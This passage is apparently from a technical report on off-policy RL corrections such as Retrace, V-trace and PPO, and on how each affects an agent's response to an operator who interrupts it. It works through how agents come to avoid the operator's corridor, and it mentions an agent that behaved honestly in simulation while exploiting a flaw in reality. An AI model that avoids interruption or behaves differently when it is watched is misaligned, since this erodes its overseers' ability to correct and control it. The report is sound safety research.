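Taking one box now looks better because most of the one-box samples come from the version of the policy that the predictor rewarded generously. Yet taking both was worth 5 more under each version. The transitions do not record which policy the predictor was responding to, so the algorithm attributes the whole difference to the action. Even one-step targets are affected, because the stored reward already reflects the old policy.

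Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a similar correlation can make a learner act as if it were influencing its own future data on purpose. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its previous action, which it cannot observe:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
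| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1. Because the discount factor is 0, the agent should maximize only the immediate reward, which means defecting. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

Q-learning with 10% exploration failed in 10 of 30 runs. In the failures that Krueger and colleagues examined most closely, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. An ε-greedy agent tends to repeat its last action, so most of its samples of cooperation come after it has cooperated, and most of its samples of defection come after it has defected. This makes cooperation look better than it is, which led the agent to cooperate without planning ahead. The algorithm averaged rewards over the agent's entire history, much like a buffer that never discards anything. Sampling from such a buffer at random would not remove the correlation,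 because each stored reward already includes the effect of the previous action.

The failures also depended on an unusual start. The researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of being punished for defecting and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without this kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect Q-learning agents to fail often.

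Failures were more common when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. They reduced the problem by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that its actions affected another learner's next reward instead of its own. With this change, Q-learning passed every time. But in a simulated news recommender, population-based training made the system change its users' interests faster, and moving the learners around did not noticeably slow this.

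## Do corrections such as Retrace remove the effect?

Multi-step targets and old data both let an operator's past stops influence what an agent learns. Off-policy corrections aim to remove that influence, usually with importance ratios. They work in the corridor if the data contain the right probabilities. Interruptions make it easy to record the wrong ones, and some corrections then fail without any visible sign.

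### Full importance sampling

The simplest correction multiplies each return by the importance ratios of all the later actions. Suppose the target policy is greedy, so it always selects "go on", while the operator reduces the real frequency of "go on" to 98%. Each recorded "go on" has a ratio of 1/0.98 and each "stop" has a ratio of 0/0.02 = 0. A trip that reaches the end contains 30 choices after the agent enters, so its reward of 1 counts as

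(1/0.98)³⁰ = 1.83

Only 54.5% of trips get that far, and the rest count as 0. The average is 0.545 × 1.83 = 1.00, the value of entering with no operator.

The price is variance, which grows quickly as interruptions become more common:

| Operator's stop rate per state | Trips that finish | Weight of a finished trip | Variance of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54.5% | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 4.2% | 23.6 | 22.6 |
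| 20% | 0.12% | 808 | 807 |

At 2%, the uncorrected return has a variance of 0.25, so the correction is practical. Frequent exploration is usually a bigger problem than rare interruptions. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on the amount of data needed. This bound grows exponentially with the length of the return once the largest ratio exceeds 1/γ.

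### How Retrace works

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, write several multi-step algorithms in one form. The target for taking A₀ in S₀ is

Q(S₀, A₀) + δ₀ + γc₁δ₁ + γ²c₁c₂δ₂ + …

where each error term δ is the difference between a one-step Expected SARSA target and the current estimate:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ · Σₐ π(a | Sₜ₊₁) · Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)

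The numbers c₁, c₂ and so on are called traces. They set how much a later error affects the estimate for an earlier action. If they are all zero, only the one-step target remains. The algorithms differ in how they choose the traces:

| Algorithm | Trace | For "go on" | For "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π/μ | 1.02 | 0 |
| Q^π(λ) | λ | λ | λ |
| Tree backup | λ · π | λ | 0 |
| Retrace | λ · min(1, π/μ) | λ | 0 |

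(Q^π(λ) is the version of naive Q(λ) that evaluates a given target policy.)

All four methods have the same fixed point, the target policy's true values. When the estimates equal those values, every error term averages zero by the Bellman equation, whichever action was recorded. Multiplying that zero average by a trace still gives zero, so the traces can't shift the fixed point.

For example, suppose the corridor estimates are already correct and the operator stops the agent in state 10. The error for "go on" in state 9 is zero, because its estimate and the best estimate in state 10 are both 1. The error for "stop" in state 10 is also zero, because its estimate of 0 matches the 0 that followed. The target for entering therefore stays at 1.00, even though the trip earned nothing.

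Having the right fixed point doesn't guarantee that the updates converge to it. Munos and colleagues prove that they do converge if no trace exceeds π/μ. Each expected update then shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, however different the two policies are. Retrace also caps its traces at 1, which stops their product from growing as it does in importance sampling. When the two policies match, the ratio is 1 and Retrace with λ = 1 uses the full return, whereas tree backup would still shorten it.

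With a greedy target, Retrace is the same as Watkins' Q(λ). With other targets, it can use some of the data recorded after an interruption. Suppose the target is the agent's own policy, which stops 1% of the time, and the operator's interventions raise the actual frequency of stops to 2.98%. The ratio of the target probability of "stop" to its actual probability is 0.01/0.0298 = 0.34, so Retrace with λ = 1 gives the errors that follow a stop about a third of their usual weight. Its estimate of the value of entering is 0.740, the same as that of one-step Expected SARSA, however often the operator intervenes.

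Retrace also converges to the optimal values if its target policy becomes greedy, even if the behaviour policy never does. This matters because an operator's interruptions may never fade. But the proof for learning from individual trips needs another technical condition. One way to meet it is for the behaviour policy to take the greedy action equally often in every state. An operator who intervenes only near a cliff may break this condition. Retrace might still converge there, and Munos and colleagues list removing the condition as an open problem.

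"Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning" tested Retrace on 60 Atari games, using a DQN-style agent that replayed short sequences. Retrace scored highest on 30 games and tree backup on 15 of the others. Both learned much faster than one-step Q-learning early on. The games contained no interruptions, so the scores measure only how well Retrace copes with exploration and old data.

Importance sampling ratios can't make up for missing data. If the operator always stops the agent in a certain state, there is no data on what happens when it goes on from there. The ratios also can't correct for a worn motor, because they compare only the probabilities of actions, and wear changes the effects of those actions.

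### V-trace and its caps

Retrace estimates action values, but many actor-critic agents estimate only a value V(S) for each state. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced V-trace, a correction for such agents. In the IMPALA system, many copies of the agent, called actors, collect experience while a central learner updates the policy. The system processes up to 250,000 frames per second, but the learner may be several updates ahead of the actors by the time their data arrive, a delay called policy lag.

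The V-trace target for a state S₀ is

V(S₀) + ρ₀δ₀ + γc₀ρ₁δ₁ + γ²c₀c₁ρ₂δ₂ + …

with δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ). Both ρ and c are importance ratios with upper limits, ρ̄ and c̄:

ρₜ = min(ρ̄, π/μ) and cₜ = min(c̄, π/μ)

As *rl-triton* (2026) explains, Retrace starts correcting from the second action because an action value is defined for a given first action. V-trace has to correct the first action too, since a state's value depends on how the policy chooses actions there.

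The error terms also differ. V-trace's δ contains no average over the target policy. If the operator stopped the agent, δ simply records that the episode ended without a reward, and only the factor ρ can reduce its influence. The cap on ρ therefore affects the fixed point, while the cap on c affects only the speed and variance of learning. V-trace settles on the values of a policy that selects each action with probability proportional to

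min(ρ̄ · μ(a | s), π(a | s))

With a greedy target, this is zero for "stop" whatever the cap, so entering the corridor is worth 1.00. With a target that stops 1% of the time, and an operator who stops the agent in 2% of states, the value depends on the cap:

| Cap ρ̄ | Chance of "stop" in the evaluated policy | Value of entering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 or more | 1.00% | 0.740 |
| 1 | 1.02% | 0.735 |
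| 0.5 | 2.02% | 0.542 |
| 0.33 or less | 2.98% | 0.403 |

Espeholt and colleagues tried caps of 1, 10 and 100 and found 1 worked best. With a cap of 1, V-trace is slightly sensitive to the operator. If the operator intervened in 10% of states, the value of entering would fall from 0.735 to 0.715.

Where an algorithm applies the cap can matter more than the size of the cap. Q-trace is a counterpart of V-trace for action values. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the capped ratio multiplies only the next action's estimate, not the whole error. With a greedy target and a cap of 1, "go on" should have a ratio of 1/0.98, but the cap reduces it to 1. Each state's value is then 0.98 times the next state's, so the value of entering is 0.98³⁰ = 0.545. This is the fully interrupted value, and this version learns it even when every probability in the log is correct. Raising the cap to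 1.03 would restore the value of entering to 1.00.

### IMPALA's comparison

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with three alternatives on five tasks in a simulated 3D world. The "one-step" variant applies ratios when it updates the policy but leaves the value estimates uncorrected. The "small constant" variant only prevents numerical errors when an action's probability is close to zero. The last variant makes no correction. They also repeated the comparison with half of each training batch drawn from a replay buffer, which widens the gap between the behaviour and target policies. Each cell shows the average final return without replay, then with it:

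| Task | V-trace | One-step | Small constant | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 46.8 / 47.1 | 51.8 / 54.7 | 44.2 / 30.4 | 40.3 / 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 / 35.8 | 35.9 / 34.4 | 27.3 / 30.2 | 29.1 / 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 / 34.5 | 25.4 / 26.4 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 5.0 / 2.8 |
| Finding goals | 229.2 / 250.8 | 215.8 / 204.8 | 107.7 / 101.5 | 94.9 / 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 / 46.9 | 43.7 / 41.6 | 41.5 / 37.6 | 16.1 / 11.2 |

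On every task, replay improved V-trace and made the uncorrected agent worse. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton found the opposite on mountain car, where uncorrected Q-learning beat Retrace. An important difference is that IMPALA also uses the old actions to update its policy directly, while Q-learning has no separate policy to update.

High scores do not show that an agent ignores interruptions. The one-step variant did best in the water maze even though it estimated the value of the behaviour policy. None of the tasks had an operator who could interrupt the agent, so the behaviour and target policies differed only because of lag and replay.

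### What if the log holds the wrong probability?

The ratios must use the true probability of the executed action, including the chance of an interruption. In the corridor, the true probability of "stop" is 2%. But an agent's software may record only the probability that its own policy assigned. IMPALA's actors, for example, send the learner their own policy's probabilities. If an operator replaced an action after the policy had selected it, those probabilities would be wrong unless an engineer adjusted them.

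The published theorems assume that the logged probabilities are correct. The results below are this report's own derivations from those theorems, not findings from the papers. Suppose the target policy is the agent's own, which now explores so little that it chooses "stop" in only one state in a million. When the operator stops the agent, the log records "stop" with a probability of one in a million. The target policy gives "stop" the same probability, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. The ratio for "go on" is also 1, so the algorithm treats the interrupted data as if the agent's own policy had produced them.

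With these ratios, Retrace's traces all equal λ, which turns it into Q^π(λ). Its fixed point is still correct, because each error term averages over the target policy without using the logged probabilities. Entering is worth 1.00. But the traces now exceed the limit of π/μ, so the guarantee that the updates will get there no longer applies. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove a weaker one, which requires

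λ < (1 − γ)/(γd)

Here d measures how far apart the two policies are. It is the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, in the state where that sum is largest. In the corridor, d = |1 − 0.98| + |0 − 0.02| = 0.04. With a discount of 0.99, λ must be below 0.01/(0.99 × 0.04) = 0.25. If the operator intervened in 10% of states, the limit would be 0.05.

The corridor estimates would converge for any λ, because the agent never returns to an earlier state and the values settle one by one from the far end. In tasks with loops, a high λ may make the estimates diverge. When Harutyunyan and colleagues trained the bicycle agent, λ = 1 stopped causing divergence at the amount of exploration this formula predicts, although they had proved the formula only for a fixed target policy.

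The result also depends on how a programmer writes Retrace. Instead of averaging over the next actions, Chen and colleagues use the recorded one and multiply its estimate by the ratio:

R + γ · (π/μ) · Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)

If the probabilities are correct, this error term has the same average as the original. When the ratios are all 1, it becomes SARSA's error term, and entering is worth 0.545. Chen and colleagues give a general bound on errors from wrong ratios, but it is too loose to help here. At a discount of 0.99, the bound is 396, although no return can exceed 100.

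V-trace fails in the same way. When all its ratios are 1, it reduces to an ordinary n-step target for the behaviour policy. Espeholt and colleagues present this as an advantage, because one algorithm can then handle both on-policy and off-policy data. Here, V-trace therefore learns 0.545 for every n, which is lower than the 0.668 from uncorrected 3-step Q-learning, because the latter takes a maximum in every third state.

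| Method | True probabilities in the log | Agent's own probabilities in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Tree backup | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrace, averaging over next actions | 1.00 | 1.00, with guaranteed convergence only for λ below 0.25 |
| Retrace, using the recorded next action | 1.00 | 0.545 |
| V-trace | 1.00 | 0.545 |
| Uncorrected 3-step Q-learning | 0.668 | 0.668 |

An engineer will probably notice if Retrace's estimates diverge, but will get no such warning with V-trace, because its ratios look exactly as they should for on-policy data.

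The same mistake prevents the correction from accounting for self-changes. If a motor fault replaces 2% of the agent's actions with "stop" and the log omits the fault, V-trace again learns 0.545. The designer might want this result if the fault is permanent, but would get it only by accident, because the log is incomplete.

With a strictly greedy target, a wrong logged probability does not affect V-trace or the original form of Retrace. The target gives "stop" a probability of zero, so the ratio is zero whatever positive probability the log contains. For other targets, Munos and colleagues suggest estimating an unknown behaviour policy from the data. A rough estimate would be enough in this example. If it were half the true rate, the ratio for "stop" would be one in 10,000, and V-trace would still value entering at 1.00. Tree backup does not need an estimate of the behaviour policy.

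### Why some algorithms put the behaviour policy back

Removing the behaviour policy's influence can slow learning. With a greedy target, the ratio for any non-greedy action is zero, so Retrace cuts returns as early as Watkins' method does. If 10% of stored actions differ from the agent's current greedy choice, a 10-step return has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of not being cut.

Rowland and colleagues therefore propose α-Retrace, which applies Retrace to a mixture of the two policies:

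new target = α · π + (1 − α) · μ

With α = 1 this is ordinary Retrace, and with α = 0 it evaluates the behaviour policy. In the corridor with a greedy π, the trace after a recorded "stop" is 1 − α instead of 0, and the evaluated policy stops in (1 − α) × 2% of states. At α = 0.5, the value of entering is 0.99³⁰ = 0.740. Gated Q(λ) reaches the same values with λ = 1 and a gate of 1 − α.

Some of this bias is harmless. The agent enters the corridor for any α above about 0.63, just as it would with ordinary Retrace. Rowland and colleagues prove that if every state has a single best action, some α below 1 leaves all the greedy choices unchanged and lets the agent learn at least as fast as ordinary Retrace does.

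Their second algorithm, C-trace, adjusts α during training to reach a chosen learning speed, measured by the contraction rate. For their Atari agents, they aimed for the speed of an uncorrected 10-step return. This makes an agent's sensitivity to its operator depend on everything else in the data. Consider a long-running task with a greedy target and the discount of 0.997 that they used with R2D2. According to their formula, C-trace reaches the desired speed when

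α × share of non-greedy actions in the data = 0.099

If an operator's overrides are the only non-greedy actions and make up 2% of all actions, ordinary Retrace already learns faster than required, so C-trace raises α towards 1 and the agent nearly ignores the operator. If exploration and old data raise the total share of non-greedy actions to 20%, C-trace lowers α to 0.49 and gives every recorded override a weight of 0.51. The extra exploration and old data have then made the agent more sensitive to the overrides, even though the operator's behaviour hasn't changed.

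On 57 Atari games, R2D2 with C-trace matched or beat both the original R2D2 and a version with Retrace. DQN with C-trace learned about as fast as DQN with uncorrected 10-step returns and reached better final scores. The R2D2 results are averages over only two runs, and the DQN results are averages over three.

### Later trace methods

Retrace can also cut returns too much because it handles each action separately. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Daley, White and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a problem much like the corridor. One action leads to the next state, the other ends the episode with no reward, and the agent collects data by choosing between them at random.

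In a version with 30 states, suppose the target policy picks its non-greedy action 5% of the time, and the agent finally reaches the reward while its greedy choice is still wrong in two states. The ratio is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 in those two states and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 in the other 28. Retrace with λ = 1 caps each 1.9 at 1, so the first action gets only 0.1² = 1% of the credit for the success. Full importance sampling would give it a weight of about 640,000, which isn't much use for learning either.

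Daley and colleagues propose recency-bounded importance sampling (RBIS), which limits the running product of the ratios instead of each ratio. The weight after t steps is

weightₜ = min(λᵗ, weightₜ₋₁ × ratioₜ)

Under RBIS with λ = 1, a non-greedy action cuts the weight to 0.1, but four greedy actions bring it back to 1, since 0.1 × 1.9⁴ is about 1.3 and the weight is capped at 1. Under Retrace it would stay at 0.1. In a small maze with a short and a long route to the goal, RBIS had the best peak performance of four methods, averaged over 1,000 runs. Its fixed point is the target policy's values, so it still removes the operator's influence if the log is correct. With a strictly greedy target, however, a non-greedy action sets the weight to zero, and no later action can restore it.

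Truncated importance sampling, which multiplies all the ratios first and then caps the product at 1, can make learning unstable. Daley and colleagues found a task with one state and two actions where the method's average update can increase the error, even though its fixed point is correct.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not removed the trade-off between speed and bias. *MINT* (2026) describes the same choice between cautious methods such as Retrace, which can weaken signals from distant rewards, and looser ones, which can introduce bias. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) extends multi-step learning to agents that, like SAC, receive a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. It builds on tree backup, so it avoids the problem of wrongly logged probabilities.

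All these guarantees assume a table of values, so they may not hold when a neural network estimates the values instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) notes that most deep off-policy methods use updates that can diverge, and develops multi-step alternatives based on methods with stronger convergence guarantees.

Interruptions can also affect learning in a way that target corrections don't address. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) uses the term "target corrections" for methods such as V-trace, which adjust how the target reflects events after a state, but not how often each state appears in the data. In a table, that frequency affects only the speed of learning. A neural network shares its limited capacity among all states, so it will tend to fit the frequent ones best. The operator's stops make the later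 corridor states rarer in the data, so the network's estimates for them may be less accurate even if every ratio is right.

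## Is PPO on-policy?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses an importance ratio, much like Retrace and V-trace, yet most people class it as on-policy. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it one of the most popular algorithms for on-policy learning, then defines its ratio against a separate "behavior policy". Both descriptions fit because PPO collects each batch with its latest policy, but then updates that policy many times before collecting more. The ratio only partly corrects for these updates, and it does almost nothing to correct for an operator's interruptions.

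### One iteration

PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly instead of deriving them from a table of action values. It raises the probability of actions that did better than the policy's average in that state and lowers the probability of the others. The difference from the average is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) describes a loop with three stages. First, several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of every action in the batch. Finally, it makes several passes over the batch, updating the policy after each small portion, or minibatch.

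The usual estimator for the second stage comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It adds up V-trace's error terms δ, but without any ratios:

estimated advantage = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

As with a λ-return, λ = 0 bootstraps after one reward and λ = 1 uses the whole recorded return. The whole return is noisier but doesn't depend on how accurate the value network is for later states.

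For the third stage, let r be the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability of it. PPO maximises the batch average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the estimated advantage, "clip" limits r to the given range, and ε is usually 0.2. (This ε has nothing to do with exploration.) If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until r reaches 1.2, after which that sample has no further effect. For a negative advantage the limit is 0.8. The minimum ensures that the clip applies only to changes that would improve the objective, so a sample can still reverse a change that went the wrong way.

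Clipping greatly improved performance in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty.

### After the first update

Before the first update on a batch, the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio is 1, the clip has no effect, and the gradient is the ordinary on-policy one. From the second update on, the policy has changed since the data were collected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10 passes over each batch as typical. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) used 3 passes of 8 minibatches, so 23 of the 24 updates on each batch were off-policy.

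According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the ratio makes each update reflect the current policy's action preferences even though the old policy collected the data. This is true of the action being updated, but what came after that action still reflects the old policy.

Suppose the corridor agent still chooses "stop" in 10% of states, the operator stops it in 2%, and the first few updates reduce the agent's own rate to 8%. Entering is worth (0.98 × 0.90)³⁰ = 0.023 under the old policy and (0.98 × 0.92)³⁰ = 0.045 under the new one, almost twice as much. PPO calculated the advantage for entering before the updates began, so that advantage is still based on 0.023. Importance sampling over the whole trip would correct this by multiplying the return by (0.92/0.90)³⁰ = 1.93, but PPO uses only the ratio for the choice at the junction.

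The states in the batch are out of date too. The new policy would reach the far end of the corridor more often than the data suggest. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, analysed the objective that PPO later clipped and showed that it matches the policy's true performance only to first order around the old policy. A small enough step that improves the objective therefore improves performance, but this leaves open how small. They also proved a bound for larger steps:

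true performance ≥ objective − 4γ/(1 − γ)² · A_max · α²

A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and α is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any state. If the probability of entering goes from 0.5 to 0.4, α is at least 0.1. With a discount of 0.99, the penalty is then at least 396 times A_max, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. PPO uses clipping as a practical substitute for the bound.

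These errors last for one batch, since the next batch comes from the new policy. The operator's influence comes back with every batch.

### What PPO learns at the junction

Now suppose the agent has learned always to go on in the corridor but enters and takes the detour with equal probability. The operator stops it in 2% of states, and the value network is accurate for the behaviour in the data. Entering is worth 0.5455 and the detour 0.8, so the junction is worth 0.6727. The advantage of entering is

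0.5455 − 0.6727 = −0.127

and the advantage of the detour is +0.127. Without the operator, entering would be worth 1.00, the junction 0.90, and entering would have an advantage of +0.10. The operator has reversed the sign.

In this batch, the samples of entering the corridor stop having an effect once the probability of entering falls to 0.4 (a ratio of 0.8). The samples of the detour stop having an effect at the same point, when its probability reaches 0.6 (a ratio of 1.2). The next batch starts from 0.4 and lowers the probability of entering again. If every batch goes as far as the clip allows, that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then 0.28, then 0.136. The detour's probability is then 0.864, which can't rise by 20%, so its samples never reach the clip, and only the size and number of the updates limit how far the policy moves. Clipping makes the agent learn to avoid the corridor over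 several batches instead of one, but it doesn't affect whether the agent learns this.

Like SARSA, PPO learns to enter the corridor only if the interrupted value of entering is above 0.8, so it avoids the corridor once the operator's stop rate exceeds 0.74%.

Unlike in Peng's Q(λ), lowering λ doesn't help in PPO either, because the target for PPO's value network has no maximum. The network learns the value of the executed behaviour, and with accurate values the average advantage of entering is −0.127 for every λ.

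What λ does affect is how quickly PPO responds to a new operator. Suppose the value network learned that every corridor state is worth 1 before the operator arrived, so it values the junction at 0.9. In the first batch with interruptions, the average advantages are:

| λ | Enter | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.100 | −0.100 |
| 0.95 | −0.143 | −0.100 |
| 1 | −0.355 | −0.100 |

With λ = 0, the agent becomes more likely to enter until the value network catches up. PPO starts to favour the detour immediately with λ = 0.95, the setting that Hilton and colleagues used.

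PPO probably would not learn the deception that evolution strategies learned in the simulation-oversight experiment, where behaving honestly in simulation allowed the agent to exploit the flaw in reality. PPO credits an action only with rewards that follow it in the same episode, and an episode in reality contains no actions taken in simulation. Its advantages therefore never reflect how behavior in simulation affects reward in reality. PPO would probably exploit the flaw in simulation instead, as empirical SARSA did, but Langlois and Everitt did not test a policy-gradient method.

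### At the interrupted step

The junction is the simple case, because the operator never intervenes there. In the corridor, the batch contains actions that the agent's policy would almost never choose. Safety systems commonly have this effect. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes "action replacement", in which a safety check replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one, either chosen at random or supplied by a failsafe controller or a person.

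Suppose the agent chooses "stop" one time in a million, and the operator stops it in state 10. That state had a value of 0.98²¹ = 0.654 and the episode ended with no reward, so the executed "stop" has an advantage of −0.654. PPO's update then depends on which probability is in the ratio's denominator.

If the software computes the denominator from the agent's own policy, the denominator is one in a million and the ratio starts at 1. PPO then treats the sample as an ordinary choice and lowers the probability of "stop". An on-policy batch would contain such a sample once in a million visits, whereas the operator supplies one in 50. In the first batch, clipping stops the decrease at 0.8 in a million, but the next batch lowers the probability further, and after ten batches it is about one in nine million. This hardly changes the agent's behaviour, but it would make "stop" harder to relearn if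 it ever became the right action.

If the override led to a good outcome, the agent would learn to copy it through the same mechanism, though slowly. If the probability of the action grows by 20% per batch, it takes 64 batches to rise from one in a million to 10%.

Overrides affect robots with continuous actions more strongly. PPO usually represents their policy as a bell curve over, say, the torque on a joint, and actions further from the centre of the curve pull harder on it. An override five standard deviations away pulls five times as hard as an action one standard deviation away. For that override, the clip takes effect before the centre has moved a twentieth of a standard deviation, but it doesn't limit the first update, which can move the centre further than that.

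If the denominator is instead the true probability of the executed action, 2%, the ratio starts at 0.00005, and the interrupted step has almost no effect on the update. If the advantage is negative, the ratio is already below 0.8, so the sample has no effect. If it is positive, the sample has a twenty-thousandth of its usual weight.

The agent still learns to avoid the corridor. The ratio at the junction is 1 in both cases. The advantage of entering is still −0.127 because the returns that followed reflect the operator's stops. V-trace also applies ratios to the later errors, so it can remove the effect when the log is correct.

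*SafeExplorer* (2026), a version of PPO for agents with a recovery controller, shows the same split in a working design. It flags each step on which the controller takes over and leaves those steps out of the policy gradient. It then replaces the value estimates during the recovery with the discounted value of the state where the recovery ended, or with a terminal reward if the recovery failed. If the operator's stop counts as a failed recovery with a reward of 0, the interrupted state gets a value of 0, and the algorithm attributes the lower return to the earlier actions. Entering still has an average value of 0.545. For a recovery controller, this is probably what the designer wants, since an agent should learn to avoid situations it needs rescuing from.

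### Separating the two uses of the old policy

Hilton and colleagues noticed that PPO uses the old policy for two unrelated purposes. One is to correct for who collected the data, which requires the behaviour policy. The other is to limit how fast the policy changes, for which any recent policy will do. They call this second one the proximal policy and give each its own place in the objective:

(π_prox / π_behav) · min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), with r = π / π_prox

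They tested this on 16 video games by delaying training on each batch by a fixed number of iterations. Ordinary PPO got worse with even a small delay. Using a recent policy in the ratio made training highly unstable because the correction was wrong. Using the policy that had collected the data kept the correction accurate but held the agent close to an old version of its policy. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data were about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 steps.

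Hilton and colleagues conclude that how fast the policy changes matters much more than how far it is from its data. Engineers often explain PPO's clip differently, saying that it keeps the policy close to its data because the data can't be trusted further away. The conclusion fits the corridor, where the clip limits how fast the agent learns to avoid the operator.

None of their games had an operator, but the separation solves a problem that frequent interruptions create for ordinary PPO. Suppose an operator stops the agent in 30% of corridor states, and the agent itself chooses "stop" 10% of the time. The true probability of an executed "go on" is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so its ratio starts at 0.9/0.63 = 1.43. Because that is above 1.2 and the action has a positive advantage, clipping removes its gradient from the start. An executed "stop" has a ratio of 0.1/0.37 = 0.27 and a negative advantage,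 so its gradient is removed too. Ordinary PPO with the correct probabilities in its log therefore learns nothing in the corridor, and the agent keeps choosing "stop" 10% of the time.

The decoupled version uses the operator's probabilities for π_behav and the agent's recent policy for π_prox. Both values of r then start at 1, the samples get weights of 1.43 and 0.27, and the agent can learn to go on. But the advantages still come from interrupted trips, so the agent would still learn to take the detour.

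### Making PPO ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. A year later, Leike and colleagues included policy-gradient methods among the algorithms that a simple modification can sometimes fix. The modification that works for SARSA is not enough for PPO, because PPO's advantages contain the rewards that followed the interruption, and redrawing an action doesn't show which rewards would have followed without the interruption.

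One way to avoid this is to end the record at the interruption. If the operator stops the agent in state 10, the algorithm leaves that step out of the policy gradient and uses the current estimate V(10) in place of the 0 that followed. The value network then learns about state 10 only from the trips that continued. Working back from the end of the corridor gives every state a value of 1.00, and entering has an advantage of +0.10 at even odds. This method needs a flag on each interrupted step but no probabilities.

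Deleting interrupted trips altogether looks similar and is worse. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories can also introduce bias. Suppose the corridor floor is wet on half of all trips, a wet trip earns 0.2 and a dry one earns 1, and the operator stops 90% of the wet ones at the entrance. With no operator, entering is worth 0.6, so the detour is better. The trips that survive deletion are mostly dry and average

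(0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2) / 0.55 = 0.93

so the agent goes in. Ending the record at the interruption gives the right answer, 0.6, because the few wet trips that continue teach the value network that a wet corridor is worth 0.2.

This works only if the operator's decision depends on the state and not on the action the agent was about to take. A safety filter that blocks only dangerous actions violates this condition. The blocked steps drop out of the gradient, so nothing discourages the agent from proposing the same action again, and it may carry out that action once the filter is gone. *SafeExplorer* addresses this by adding a separate term to the objective to train the policy on the recovery actions.

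V-trace-style ratios are another option, but they need the operator's true probabilities. A critic that averages over the agent's own next actions, as Expected SARSA does, needs neither flags nor probabilities, but it gives up the long returns that make PPO robust to a poor value network. Schulman and colleagues warn that the resulting bias can lead a policy-gradient method to a bad solution even with unlimited data. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal by Riedl and Harrison to continue the interrupted episode in simulation, which requires a good simulator.

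Unlike Q-learning, flags can distinguish an operator's stops from faults. If a worn motor also stops the agent in 1% of states and only the operator's stops are flagged, the faults still affect the returns. Entering is then worth 0.99³⁰ = 0.740, and the agent takes the detour because of its motor, however often the operator intervenes.

All of these changes lower the reward the agent collects while the operator is present. An agent that enters half the time averages 0.673 per episode. A version of PPO that ignores the operator raises the probability of entering to 0.6 in the first batch, and the average falls to 0.647, then to 0.545 by the time the agent always enters. Ordinary PPO's average rises towards 0.8 over the same period. An engineer who compared the two by their training curves would keep ordinary PPO, which learns to avoid the operator.

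## What happens when language models learn from delayed data?

Developers now use PPO and related algorithms to train language models, often on tasks where software can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The reward usually comes only after the last token, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

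Many projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped ratio but has no value network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token of an answer gets the same advantage.

People usually class GRPO as on-policy, but *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives it without assuming anything about which policy generated the data, so it can also be interpreted as off-policy. In practice, the data rarely come from exactly the policy being trained. They may be several updates old, or the weights may change while the model is partway through an answer. The software that generates the answers may also compute slightly different probabilities from the training software. The training library verl therefore implements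 the decoupled objective of Hilton and colleagues, which separates the policy that generated the data from the recent policy that PPO uses as its reference for clipping.

### How old can the data be?

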